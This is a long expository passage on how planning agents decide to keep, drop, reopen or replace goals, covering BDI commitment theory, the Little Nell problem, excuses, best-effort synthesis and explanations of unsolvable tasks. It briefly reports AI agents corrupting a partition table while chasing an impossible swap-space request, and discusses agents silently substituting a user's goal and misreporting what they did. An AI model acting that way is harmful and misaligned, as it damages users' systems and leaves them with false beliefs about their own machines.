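None of these rules is right everywhere, but a ceiling on value is the most useful for deciding when to drop a goal. The user can set the ceiling by stating the most that any success could be worth. Suppose the 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years and values no future at more than 1,000 times that. A one-in-ten-million chance of living forever is then worth only about a day and a half of effort. The chance of living to 1,000, about 0.6 per cent in the earlier example, would still be worth several years, because the value of a life that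 long is far below the ceiling.

An agent that is unsure how to value outcomes should apply the ceiling last, after averaging the utility functions it is considering. If even one of those functions is unbounded, the average is unbounded too. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent could therefore become reckless by giving even a small weight to a reckless theory.

The same rule can be dangerous when the agent is assessing harm. Suppose it measures the badness of x deaths as

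$$\frac{x}{x + 1{,}000{,}000}$$

An agent with a low limit on how bad it can rate any outcome would prefer a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people to a 1.1 per cent chance of killing 100 million, because it rates both disasters close to the limit. To avoid this, the agent should count every death equally, up to the largest number it could possibly cause. But then a stranger could strongly influence it by threatening to kill everyone, because even a one in 10 billion chance of that amounts to 0.8 expected deaths.

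Ignoring small probabilities would deal with the stranger, but it would also rule out useful precautions. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 chemical plants and skips the daily safety check at each one because each skipped check has only a one in a million chance of causing an explosion. Over ten years, it should expect three or four explosions. The agent should add up a risk over every plant and every day before deciding whether the risk is small.

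The agent should also ask what a small probability is based on. The estimated chance of an explosion comes from accident records and known chemistry, while the only support for the stranger's threat is that nobody can rule it out. An agent can reasonably act on the first and dismiss the second, even if it would assign both the same probability. This test is weakest for new kinds of disaster, which have no record and sometimes no known mechanism. If an action might cause one, the agent should ask a person before acting.

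## Keeping, dropping and reopening a commitment

A commitment is an agent's disposition to keep a goal until a stated condition for dropping it holds. Without commitments, an agent would abandon goals too easily, but if it could never drop a goal, it would pursue impossible ones forever. Researchers have tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal and how often it should check the condition.

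### Why agents commit to goals

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that agents need intentions because they have limited time to think. As Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, he treated an intention as a partial plan that the agent has committed to carrying out.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists what an intention does for an agent. An intention requires the agent to find a way to carry it out, rules out incompatible options, and gives the agent something to measure its progress against. For example, a library that commits to scanning its archive in June has to find a second scanner, turns down requests to borrow the first, and counts the scanned pages each week.

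*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes Bobby, a household robot without this stability. Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone asks it to clean the house, and stops cleaning when someone else asks it to clean a car, so it never finishes anything. After two software updates, Bobby keeps its commitments but can't reschedule them, so a three-hour cleaning job makes it miss its shopping trip and leaves the household without dinner.

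### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to specify when an agent can drop a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005) sets out in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. An agent x has a persistent goal p when all three of these hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER } p)\\
&\text{BEL}(x, \neg p)\\
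&\text{BEFORE}\bigl(\text{BEL}(x, p) \vee \text{BEL}(x, \Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER } p)\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

In words, the agent wants p to become true later and believes that it isn't true yet. Before it stops wanting p, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. (The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always".)

Cohen and Levesque also let an agent hold a goal relative to a reason q. This adds a third condition under which the agent may drop the goal, BEL(x, ¬q), which means that the agent believes the reason no longer holds. For example, a courier delivering medicine can turn back on hearing that the patient has recovered.

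The definition does not specify how the agent comes to believe that p will never be true. An agent satisfies the definition whether it forms this belief after one failed attempt or waits for a mathematical proof. A planning agent therefore needs a separate source for the belief, such as a certificate or an estimate of the chance that p will become true.

The definition also requires a great deal of certainty, because in this logic an agent believes something only if it is true in every history of the world that the agent considers possible. Someone who sees a one in ten million chance of living for a million years still considers such a history possible, so they could never drop the goal as impossible. Counting a probability above 1 − ε as belief would fix this, but such beliefs can't be safely combined. An agent could believe of each of ten million lottery tickets that it will lose, and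 then wrongly conclude that no ticket will win. The agent should therefore estimate the chance of the whole goal directly.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found a stranger problem. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues a goal forever. They prove that a persistent goal will come true if the agent is never wrong in believing it achieved and doesn't come to believe it impossible before dropping it. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only after believing the goal achieved or impossible. By assumption, it doesn't believe the goal impossible, so it must believe the goal achieved, and that belief is correct.

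In Singh's example, which Creel quotes, the goal is for the German politician Helmut Kohl to be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never decides this is impossible, Kohl will get there, even if neither of them tries.

The problem comes from the assumption that no agent persists with a goal forever. Combined with the definition, this assumption implies that an agent with an unreachable goal will always come to believe that the goal is unreachable, unless it wrongly thinks it has succeeded. Real agents may never come to believe this, because a search for a plan may run forever if no plan exists. Creel's revised theory drops the assumption, and its agents act intentionally exactly when they can form plans to bring about their goals.

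Singh also noticed that an agent can't have a persistent goal of doing what it has just done, because having a persistent goal requires believing that the goal is not yet true. This would prevent an agent from intending the same action twice in a row. Creel's answer is to tie the intention to an outcome. A climber who jumps for a ledge and misses can intend to jump again, because the climber's aim is to be in a position to grab the ledge, and the first jump didn't achieve that.

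### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* distinguishes three strategies by when they let an agent drop an intention.

| Commitment | When the agent drops the intention | The courier, if the only bridge closes | The courier, if the patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only when it believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Delivers anyway |
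| Single-minded | Also when it no longer believes success is achievable | Stops | Delivers anyway |
| Open-minded | Also when it no longer wants the outcome | Stops | Stops |

A blind agent is unsuitable for goals that might be impossible. The single-minded agent looks like Cohen and Levesque's, but it gives up a goal once it no longer believes the goal is achievable, while theirs must believe that the goal will never happen. Being unsure whether a goal is achievable is therefore enough for the single-minded agent to give it up, but not for Cohen and Levesque's.

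The laboratory in the section on stopping rules gave its protein a 30 per cent chance of being able to crystallise. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that it can achieve its goals. The laboratory doesn't believe this, so under their requirement it could never adopt the goal. Cohen and Levesque's definition lets it start, because the laboratory considers success possible. But failed batches never bring the chance down to zero, so the laboratory could never give up on grounds of impossibility. Under the stopping rule, it should try 13 batches. The laboratory can get this result by making the goal relative to a reason q, "the next batch is worth its cost".

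A goal should also count as achievable only if the agent can achieve it by acceptable means. Van Zee and colleagues describe a case in which Bobby intends to buy both food and cleaning equipment but can afford only one. The two intentions may still be consistent if Bobby could rob a bank between the purchases, and Bobby's plans may then imply that it will. An agent that drops goals only when they are strictly impossible would keep both intentions. It should instead check whether any plan it is allowed to follow would work.

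### How often to reconsider

An agent can notice that a goal has become impossible only if it checks, and checking takes time. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. They varied how fast the world changed and compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity.

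Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared. In these experiments and later ones, performance also depended on how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a check costs as much time as d steps of work, the agent checks every k steps, and at each step there is a small chance λ that the goal becomes impossible. On average this happens about halfway between two checks, so the agent wastes k/2 steps before it finds out. The total waste per step is roughly

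$$\frac{d}{k} + \frac{\lambda k}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest when } k = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\lambda}}$$

If a check takes one step and λ is 1 in 50, the agent should check every ten steps. If λ is 1 in 5,000, it should check every 100 steps. So when the world changes a hundred times more slowly, the agent should check only ten times less often.

An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know λ in advance. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later built agents that decided while running whether to reconsider. These agents used Russell and Wefald's method to weigh the expected benefit of more thinking against the loss from delaying action, and they outperformed agents with fixed policies.

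An agent can often do better still by watching for particular events. If a courier's route depends on one bridge, a message that the bridge has closed is more useful than a review every ten minutes. The agent then needs scheduled checks only for changes that no message would report.

### The Little Nell problem

An agent can also wrongly drop a goal because it expects its own plan to succeed. *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) gives the standard example. Nell is tied to a railway track as a train approaches. Dudley, the planner, knows that he must move her if the train is going to hit her, so he makes a plan to do so and predicts that he will carry it out. He then predicts that the train won't hit her, so he deletes the plan as unnecessary. Deleting it puts her back in danger, so he makes the plan again. Depending on the program, Dudley either keeps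 making and deleting the plan or concludes that Nell is safe without his help.

Dudley can't solve this by ignoring predictions of success, because they are sometimes a good reason to stop. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason, 2016) describes Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend and then learns that a friend is bringing some, so he should drop the errand. A planning agent has to distinguish Alex's situation from Dudley's.

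One early proposal was that Dudley should act because Nell *might* be hit, which remains true after he has made a plan. Thomason objects that Alex's friend might also forget the beer, yet Alex is still right to stay at home. Cohen and Levesque's agents avoid the mistake because believing that Nell will be safe is not one of their grounds for dropping a goal. Thomason finds those agents "overly resolute", however, since they would keep a goal even after a better opportunity came up or they learned that the goal would come about anyway. Allowing agents to drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds meets part of this objection, but the designer still has to decide which reasons to list.

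Thomason's own solution is that an agent should drop its intention if it believes the goal would come about even if it followed no plan for achieving it. The condition has to cover every such plan. If Dudley knows two routes to the track and asks only what would happen without the first, he will conclude that he would take the second and save Nell, and he will wrongly drop the first. Asking what would happen if he did "nothing" is too vague, because he would do something else, such as cook breakfast.

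Van Zee and colleagues similarly separate beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions from those that don't. "Nell will be safe" depends on Dudley's intention to rescue her, so he can't use it to cancel that intention. "My friend is bringing beer" doesn't depend on anything Alex intends.

The rule gives no definite answer when two agents rely on each other. Suppose Dudley and a colleague each promise to rescue Nell if the other doesn't. Each can conclude that she will be safe without him, and then nobody goes. If each expects the other to reason this way, they both go. Thomason accepts this limitation and points out that common sense gives no definite answer either. Dudley and his colleague could decide who goes by talking to each other.

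Cohen and Levesque's condition for dropping an impossible goal has a similar problem, because it requires the agent to believe only that p will *never happen*, not that the agent *can't* bring it about. An agent that expects to lose interest in learning the violin could use that prediction to justify stopping. The definition of practical impossibility avoids this by assuming that the agent follows its best plan.

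### Intending what one believes impossible

The traditional view in philosophy is that nobody can intend to do what they believe is impossible. Rao and Georgeff build a version of this into their logic. In 1992 the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argued against the traditional view with the example of a man whose broken-down car is blocking his neighbour's. The man believes the battery is dead and the car can't start, but he tries to start it anyway to pacify the neighbour. Earlier philosophers gave similar examples, including a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer he wrongly believes has drowned.

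Fred Adams objected that such a view can't explain what makes an attempt an attempt at one thing and not another. If belief in success doesn't matter, a person could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing. Ludwig (1995) defends his view against Adams in *Trying the Impossible*. One plausible answer is that people normally start cars by turning the key, whereas typing has no such connection with flying. The driver can use a recognisable method without expecting it to work this time.

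In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri tested whether ordinary people think someone can intend to do what they believe is impossible. In their first experiment, 540 Americans read one of five stories in which somebody believes an action is either possible or impossible and says they will do it. In one, a captured soldier says, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the person intended the action. The average was 6.32 when the person thought it possible and 5.25 when they thought it impossible, still well above the midpoint of 4.

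The second experiment used the story of Sabrina, a physicist who says she will solve a proof she believes is impossible. When participants had to choose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94 per cent said she intended to solve it. When the choice was between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", only 46 per cent said she actually intended to. The third experiment kept the second pair of options but added that Sabrina cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and 82 per cent said she actually intended to solve it.

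These results are strong evidence that the everyday idea of intention allows for such cases, but weaker evidence about people who are certain they will fail. A person who says "I will" may not sound certain of failing, and the average rating for whether the characters believed the action impossible was only 5.45 out of 7. Buckwalter and colleagues also stress that they did not test whether such intentions are rational.

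A planning agent may pursue a goal it believes impossible if the attempt is worthwhile for other reasons. It should then commit to the attempt, and none of its other plans should rely on success. For example, a driver who believes his car won't start has a good reason to turn the key if doing so may calm his neighbour, but he has no reason to book a dinner across town on the assumption that the car will start.

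### When stubbornness helps

People often keep goals longer than seems sensible. Psychologists have usually explained this by the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue because of time or money already spent. But *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly) describes a study in which people chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to stick with their choice after seeing the costs, even though they had invested nothing in it.

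Holton and colleagues give three reasons why this might be useful:

- **Saving effort:** Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe in the shop. A housemate can also pick up the pasta.
- **Resisting interference:** The decision protects the cook from a takeaway that looks tempting at seven in the evening but would have seemed a poor choice at noon.
- **Supplying motivation:** Footballers may play for health or friendship, but during the match they try to score. The concrete goal guides them when the original purpose is too distant to do so.

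None of these reasons justifies pursuing an impossible goal. Saving effort helps little if the plan can't work, and a concrete goal can keep people going after it has stopped serving its purpose. The first two reasons apply to any agent with limited time and frequent interruptions, including Bobby. The third depends on how an agent's motivation works, so it may not apply to a program that needs no encouragement.

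Holton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which participants worked towards a goal while receiving updates on its value and on the value of alternatives. As participants progressed, they paid less attention to the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. A similar policy would be good for a planning agent, which can ignore most new opportunities while it works as long as it keeps checking whether its current goal is still achievable.

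Dropping a goal can also be good for people. Holton and colleagues report a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, in which people who were better able to detach from goals had less stress and fewer negative feelings. Among people at risk of depression, however, those better able to detach had more depressive symptoms. Holton and colleagues suggest that depression may make people give up too readily. These are correlations, so they don't show that dropping a particular goal would make somebody happier. They fit the view that an agent should judge each goal on the evidence rather than habitually quitting or persisting.

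### A record for each dropped goal

Verdicts of impossibility sometimes turn out to be wrong, so an agent that drops a goal should record the reason, the date and the change in evidence that would make it look again. The library's scanning project might leave this record:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Images of all 3 million pages by 30 June |
| Date dropped | 31 May |
| Reason | The building will be open for 220 hours, in which two scanners can process at most 1.32 million pages |
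| Assumptions | The page count, the scanners' speed and the opening hours |
| Reopen if | The library can open at night, or other libraries can supply at least 1.68 million of the pages |
| Plans affected | An online exhibition in July |

The figure of 1.68 million is useful because it is exactly what the two scanners can't cover, so anyone who hears of an offer can tell at once whether it matters. "Reopen if circumstances change" would be useless, because circumstances always change. The list of affected plans matters too because, as van Zee and colleagues note, dropping one intention can remove the support for others, which the agent may then also have to drop.

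*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) shows how a computer could store such a history. In its example, a student believes she has passed all her exams until she learns from a notice that she has failed one. The record keeps the old belief and the period when she held it, then adds the new belief and her plan to resit the exam. A reader can later reconstruct what she believed at any time and why she changed her plans.

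Dates also help an agent tell a mistake from a change in the world. McDermott complained that AI programs confused the two. If a car won't start because the tank is empty, either it never had petrol or the driver has used it up. If the library reopens its project because its hours now extend into the night, the old verdict was right when the agent made it. If somebody typed an extra zero in the page count, the verdict was always wrong, and the agent should check every other conclusion that relied on the same figure.

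Reopening a goal means estimating its chances of success again, and the agent may still decide not to resume it. Even with night opening, the library would have to reach four times the scanning record.

If the agent dropped a goal because of its cost, very little evidence may be enough to reverse the decision. After 13 failed batches, the laboratory put the chance that its protein can crystallise at 9.8 per cent, just below the 10 per cent at which another batch pays for itself. Evidence that is only about 2 per cent more likely if the protein can crystallise than if it can't would bring the chance back to 10 per cent. To avoid repeatedly stopping and starting over small changes in the evidence, the laboratory could wait until the chance reaches 20 per cent, which would take evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the protein can crystallise as if it can't. The higher threshold makes sense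 if restarting has its own costs, such as setting up the equipment again.

A price change can reopen a goal without new evidence about whether it is possible. If each batch cost $500 instead of $1,000, the laboratory should make up to 20 attempts in total, so it would have seven left.

An agent needs far stronger evidence to reopen a goal that looks practically impossible. Suppose it puts the chance of success at one in a million and would resume work if that rose to 1 per cent. It would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the goal is achievable as if it isn't. A hopeful newspaper article won't be that strong, but a successful demonstration might be.

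No agent can list every discovery that might prove it wrong, so it should also give important goals a review date, with earlier dates in fields that are changing quickly. The reviewer can start with the assumptions in the record. For example, if a verdict depends on an unproved conjecture, the reviewer can check whether anyone has since disproved it.

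## Replacing a goal that cannot be reached

When a planning agent judges a goal out of reach, the goal itself gives little help in choosing what to do next. A goal only separates success from failure, so a library that sets out to scan 3 million pages in June fails whether it scans none of them or all but one. To choose a replacement, the agent has to know why the goal was worth having. The library could:

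- Achieve part of the goal. If each of its two scanners matches the record of 12,000 pages a day, they can cover 528,000 pages on June's 22 weekdays, starting with those that readers request most.
- Weaken it. At the same rate, all 3 million pages would take 125 working days, so a deadline at the end of the year might be realistic.
- Change the circumstances that block it, for example by asking other libraries for scans they already have.
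- Return to its purpose. If the pages were for an online exhibition in July, a few hundred images may be enough.
- Drop the goal, under the conditions in the previous section.

### Choosing which part to achieve

In oversubscription planning, an agent lacks the resources to achieve all its goals, so it looks for the most valuable set it can achieve. Smith's *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* gives the example of a Mars rover with eight units of energy. Scientists want a rock sample and an image from location 1, an image from location 2 and a sample from location 3. A sample takes three units and an image takes one. Driving from the start takes four units to location 1 or 2 and six to location 3. Driving between locations takes two units from 1 to 2, four from 2 to 3 and five from 1 to 3.

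Suppose a sample is worth 5 points and an image 2.

| Experiments | Energy needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sample at 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Images at 1 and 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Sample and image at 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Sample at 3 | 9 | 5 |
| All four | 18 | 14 |

The rover should take both the sample and the image at location 1. From its starting point, the sample needs seven units and the image five. A planner that calculated the units for each experiment separately would miss this option, because its total of twelve would count the drive to location 1 twice.

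Taking the most valuable experiment first can also go wrong. If the rover had nine units of energy and the sample at location 3 were worth 6 points, this rule would send it there and use up all its energy, although the two experiments at location 1 are together worth 7 points. Smith instead treats the task as an orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a network of cities.

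An agent may lose part of its budget when it already has a plan. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026, *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*) study how to shorten such a plan by deleting actions without adding or reordering any. Spacecraft operators may prefer this because they have already checked the original commands. In one example, the first action uses 10 units of the budget and achieves a goal worth 1, while the second uses 5 and achieves a goal worth 2 but works only after the first. If the budget falls from 15 to 10, the agent can keep only the first action and must give up the more valuable goal.

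Del Toro and colleagues prove that even this restricted problem is NP-complete. If every goal is worth exactly as much as it uses of the budget, asking whether a budget of T can achieve goals worth T is the same as asking whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly T, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

All of this assumes that the agent knows what each goal is worth. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) instead assumes that users' preferences are hard to determine and can't be reduced to a single score. The agent can then offer every achievable set of goals that would become unachievable if another goal were added, as *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) recommends. With eight units of energy, the rover has two such sets, one with both experiments at location 1 and the other with the two images. The scientists can choose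 between them without scoring the goals.

### Excuses

Sometimes a small change in the world would make the whole goal achievable. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues call such a change an excuse in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010). In their example, someone tells a household robot to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. If the robot reports that it could do the job with the door unlocked, the person knows how to help.

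An excuse changes facts about the starting situation or adds objects to it, such as a key. It can't remove objects or change any fact that could itself make the goal true. Otherwise, an excuse for failing to tidy a table could always be to change the starting situation so that the table was already tidy.

Suppose a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1 and door 2 to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Many changes would help, so Göbelbecker and colleagues narrow them down:

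1. An *acceptable* excuse changes nothing unnecessary. Moving both keys to room 0 would work, but moving either one is enough.
2. A *good* excuse is an acceptable one that no deeper excuse explains. "Door 1 is unlocked" is not good, because the robot could unlock door 1 itself if door 2 were open. Two excuses that explain each other both count as good. For example, with door 2 open the robot could eventually fetch key 2, and with key 2 it could open door 2.
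3. A *perfect* excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, based on an estimate of how hard each change would be to make.

If the number of new objects is limited, finding an excuse is about as hard as planning in the worst case. Without a limit, whether an excuse exists can be undecidable, because the new objects can act as the endless tape of a Turing machine.

Some impossible tasks have no excuse. The corridor robot in the section on proofs needs four units of fuel, but its tank holds only three. An excuse can't move the robot, because its position is the goal, and can't add fuel, because the tank is already full. Only a new action or a bigger tank would help. Göbelbecker and colleagues don't consider changes to the actions because there are far too many to search, so an agent that finds no excuse should also ask whether somebody could give it a new tool.

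### Best-effort strategies

A goal may also be achievable only if other people cooperate. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a robot building an arch of blocks near a person who can move the blocks. (LTLf is a logic for stating goals about sequences of events.) The robot can't guarantee an arch, because the person can always take it apart, so a standard planner would give up. But the person might leave the arch alone or even help.

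A strategy for the agent specifies what it does after every possible history. A strategy for the environment, γ, specifies how everything else responds. The agent's strategy σ₁ *dominates* σ₂ if, for every γ,

$$\sigma_2 \text{ succeeds against } \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_1 \text{ succeeds against } \gamma$$

A strategy σ₁ *strictly dominates* σ₂ if it succeeds against every γ that σ₂ succeeds against, and also against some γ that defeats σ₂. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

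Suppose a courier robot has to deliver a parcel to an office with a front and a back door, and doesn't know which of them the porter has left open.

| Strategy | Neither open | Front open | Back open | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait outside | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Try the front only | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Try the back only | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
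| Try the front, then the back | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Trying both doors strictly dominates the other three strategies, so it is the only best-effort strategy in the table, even though it fails if both doors are locked.

If the porter always leaves at least one door open, trying both is a winning strategy because it always works. A winning strategy strictly dominates every strategy that sometimes fails, and no strategy can strictly dominate it. So whenever winning strategies exist, they are exactly the best-effort ones.

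A best-effort strategy always exists. In a small case like the courier's, the robot can start with any strategy and switch whenever another strictly dominates it. After each switch, the robot succeeds in every situation it did before and in at least one more. There are only four situations, so the switching must end, and it ends at a best-effort strategy.

That argument isn't enough for tasks with infinitely many possible histories. For these, De Giacomo and colleagues ask after each history whether the agent can force success, can succeed only with cooperation, or can't succeed at all. If a strategy does worse than it could after some history, they replace it from that point on. Repeating this for every history produces a best-effort strategy.

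The agent's strategy combines the solutions to two games, one in which the environment opposes the agent and one in which it helps. The agent follows the first solution wherever it can force success, and the second wherever success is possible but not guaranteed.

The time needed to find a best-effort strategy can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the goal's description. But Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin prove in *Best-Effort Synthesis: Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up* that looking for a guaranteed strategy is just as hard in the worst case. When the goal is simply to reach a certain state, the time grows much more slowly with the length of the goal, though still exponentially with the number of facts in the model. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) compared three implementations in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, and the fastest outperformed leading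 tools that look only for guaranteed strategies.

### When best effort gives no guidance

Suppose the courier has time to try only one door. Trying the front can work when trying the back would fail, and vice versa, so neither strategy dominates the other and the definition doesn't determine which to choose. The courier needs more information about the porter. If the front door is open on 70 per cent of days and the back door on 40 per cent, the courier should try the front.

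If both doors are locked for good, every strategy fails, so none strictly dominates another and all count as best effort, even throwing the parcel into a river. De Giacomo and colleagues' method then lets the agent take any action whose preconditions hold. The AI agents that corrupted a computer's partition table while trying to create 20,000 GB of swap space were making their "best effort" in this sense, because no action available to them could have created the partition.

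The definition also leaves out the resources an attempt uses and its probability of success. Suppose the porter has come back at night to open a door only once in ten years. A courier that goes home gives up that chance, so by the definition it isn't making its best effort. An agent with limited resources therefore still needs a stopping rule.

### Goals in tiers

A user can state in advance what the agent should protect if its main goal fails. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) let the user list goals in tiers, where achieving a higher tier always achieves the lower ones too. At each step, the agent guarantees the highest tier it can. Without giving up that guarantee, it also keeps open the highest further tier it could reach if the environment cooperates.

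In their example, a cleaning robot starts in Office A with three tiers:

1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II first, then Office D.

The robot can reach Office D through the other offices, but a manager can close the gates to the lab at any time. The robot should clean Office D first, then go to the lab if the gates are still open. If it went to the lab first, the manager might lock it in and Office D would stay dirty. This plan gives up the third tier to guarantee the first. A best-effort strategy for the first tier alone might stop after cleaning Office D, while a best-effort strategy for the second tier might go to the lab first and get trapped.

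A strategy of this kind always exists, and the cost of finding it grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

The user who wanted more swap space could have set these tiers:

1. The computer still starts.
2. The computer still starts and has more swap space than before.
3. The computer still starts and has 20,000 GB of swap space.

The third tier is impossible on that machine, but the first still rules out any action that might corrupt the partition table. But the method protects only what somebody thought to list, so the agent may delete the user's photographs to make room if no tier covers them.

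### Explaining why there is no plan

A user choosing a replacement needs to know what blocked the original goal. Certificates prove that no plan exists, but they are "not very satisfying as explanations", according to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021).

If the user has several goals, the agent can show which of them clash. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use minimal conflicts and minimal corrections. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if the user gives up any one of them. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user can give up to make the rest achievable, with none given up unnecessarily.

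The rover with eight units of energy has two minimal conflicts. The first is the sample at location 3, which needs nine units by itself. The second is the sample at location 1 and the image at location 2, which need ten units together. Every correction has to include at least one goal from each conflict, so the scientists have to give up the sample at location 3 and either the sample at location 1 or the image at location 2.

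Real tasks can have too many conflicts to list. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals. These goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal was worth points, but the planner wasn't given the point values. One group chose from a fixed set of questions, such as why the plan left out a certain goal. The other group could also ask questions in their own words, which a language model translated for the planner. The model also explained the planner's answers.

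The two groups did almost equally well, averaging 20.5 and 20.8 points out of a possible 27, and only about one person in seven found the best set of goals. The group with the language model asked half as many questions and found the explanations more helpful. The study tested members of the public on a single task with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, but it suggests that conversation makes conflicts easier to explore without much improving the goals people choose.

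If there is only one goal, the agent can point to a waypoint, a condition that every plan would have to meet on the way. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) give the example of a passenger who wants one taxi for herself and three friends. Every plan would at some point have three people in the taxi, but new city rules allow only two.

An impossible task has no plans to take waypoints from, so Sreedharan and colleagues first remove details until a plan exists. They find the waypoints of the simplified task, restore the details and look for the first waypoint that the agent can no longer reach. For the robot with the two locked doors, they could ignore the lock on door 2. Every plan would then enter room 2, pick up key 1 and unlock door 1. With the lock restored, the robot fails at the first step, so it can report that it can't get into room 2, where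 the key is.

Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend the idea to systems that combine separate steps with continuous quantities such as speed. The method, described in Sarwar's thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, finds waypoints by looking for the longest sequence that candidate routes share. For example, the routes A-B-D-E and A-C-D-E share A, D and E. The agent then reports the earliest waypoint it can't reach. The search only covers plans up to a set length, so a longer plan might still reach that waypoint.

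### Whose goal it is

An agent can replace its own goals freely. It can also replace the intermediate goals it sets itself while working for somebody else, as long as the new ones still serve the user's goal and respect the user's limits. If an agent is booking a flight to Rome and its usual booking site is down, it can use another without asking. But if there are no flights to Rome, it shouldn't book one to Naples instead.

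When the goal belongs to the user, the agent should report the obstacle and ask what to do. If it silently substitutes another goal, it decides for the user which part of the original mattered, and it may guess wrong. A user who asks for 20,000 GB of swap space may want programs to stop running out of memory, may have meant 20,000 MB, or may be checking how the computer handles an absurd request. A 20 GB partition would suit the first two users but spoil the third user's test. If the agent then reports only that it has created the swap space, even a user who is happy with the result will believe something false about their computer.

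The agent also shouldn't make the change described in an excuse without permission. The kitchen door may be locked because the floor is wet, or because someone wants to keep the robot out. The robot can usefully tell its owner, "I could do this if the door were unlocked", but it still needs permission to force the lock.

A useful report describes the obstacle, how sure the agent is about it, and what the user would give up with each alternative. For the swap space, the agent might write: "This disk has 500 GB, so I can't create a 20,000 GB partition. I could create one of 20 GB, or you could add storage. Which would you prefer, or did you mean something else?" Such questions are a normal part of planning. Drawing on experience with Mars missions, Smith argues in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that planning begins before people have settled their goals.

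Asking has a cost, and an agent that asked about every detail would be useless. The user can reduce the number of questions by approving some substitutions in advance, as online grocery customers do when they accept another brand of milk. If the user can't be reached and waiting would do harm, the agent can take a step that is easy to undo and report it at once. It should still wait before doing anything irreversible. (The next section covers tests of whether AI agents report such obstacles or hide them.)

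### Replacing the wish for an extremely long life

The agent should first tell the 40-year-old who asked for help living to a million that this is practically impossible. If the agent silently wrote a diet and exercise plan instead, the person might think the plan served the original goal.

A waypoint gives a short explanation of why the goal is out of reach. Every plan for a million-year life has to get the person past the longest life on record, and no existing treatment would make that likely. An excuse would need at least a treatment that stops ageing and a far lower risk of death from everything else. One person can't bring about either change, though they could donate to research on the treatment.

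A person who wants to live for a million years can easily achieve part of that goal, because each extra year of healthy life has value, whereas a half-built bridge is useless. The person could therefore replace the goal with living as long as possible in good health, which also avoids choosing an arbitrary target age.

Tiers would be a poor way to state this wish. Suppose the person lists living to 90, to 1,000 and to a million. The agent can't guarantee even the first, because the person might die in an accident tomorrow. When no tier is certain, De Giacomo and colleagues' method keeps open the highest tier that is still possible, however unlikely. If an experimental treatment offered the only chance of a million years, the agent would have to choose it, even if it would probably kill the person before 90. The agent should instead compare probabilities and values, with a ceiling on the value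 of any lifespan.

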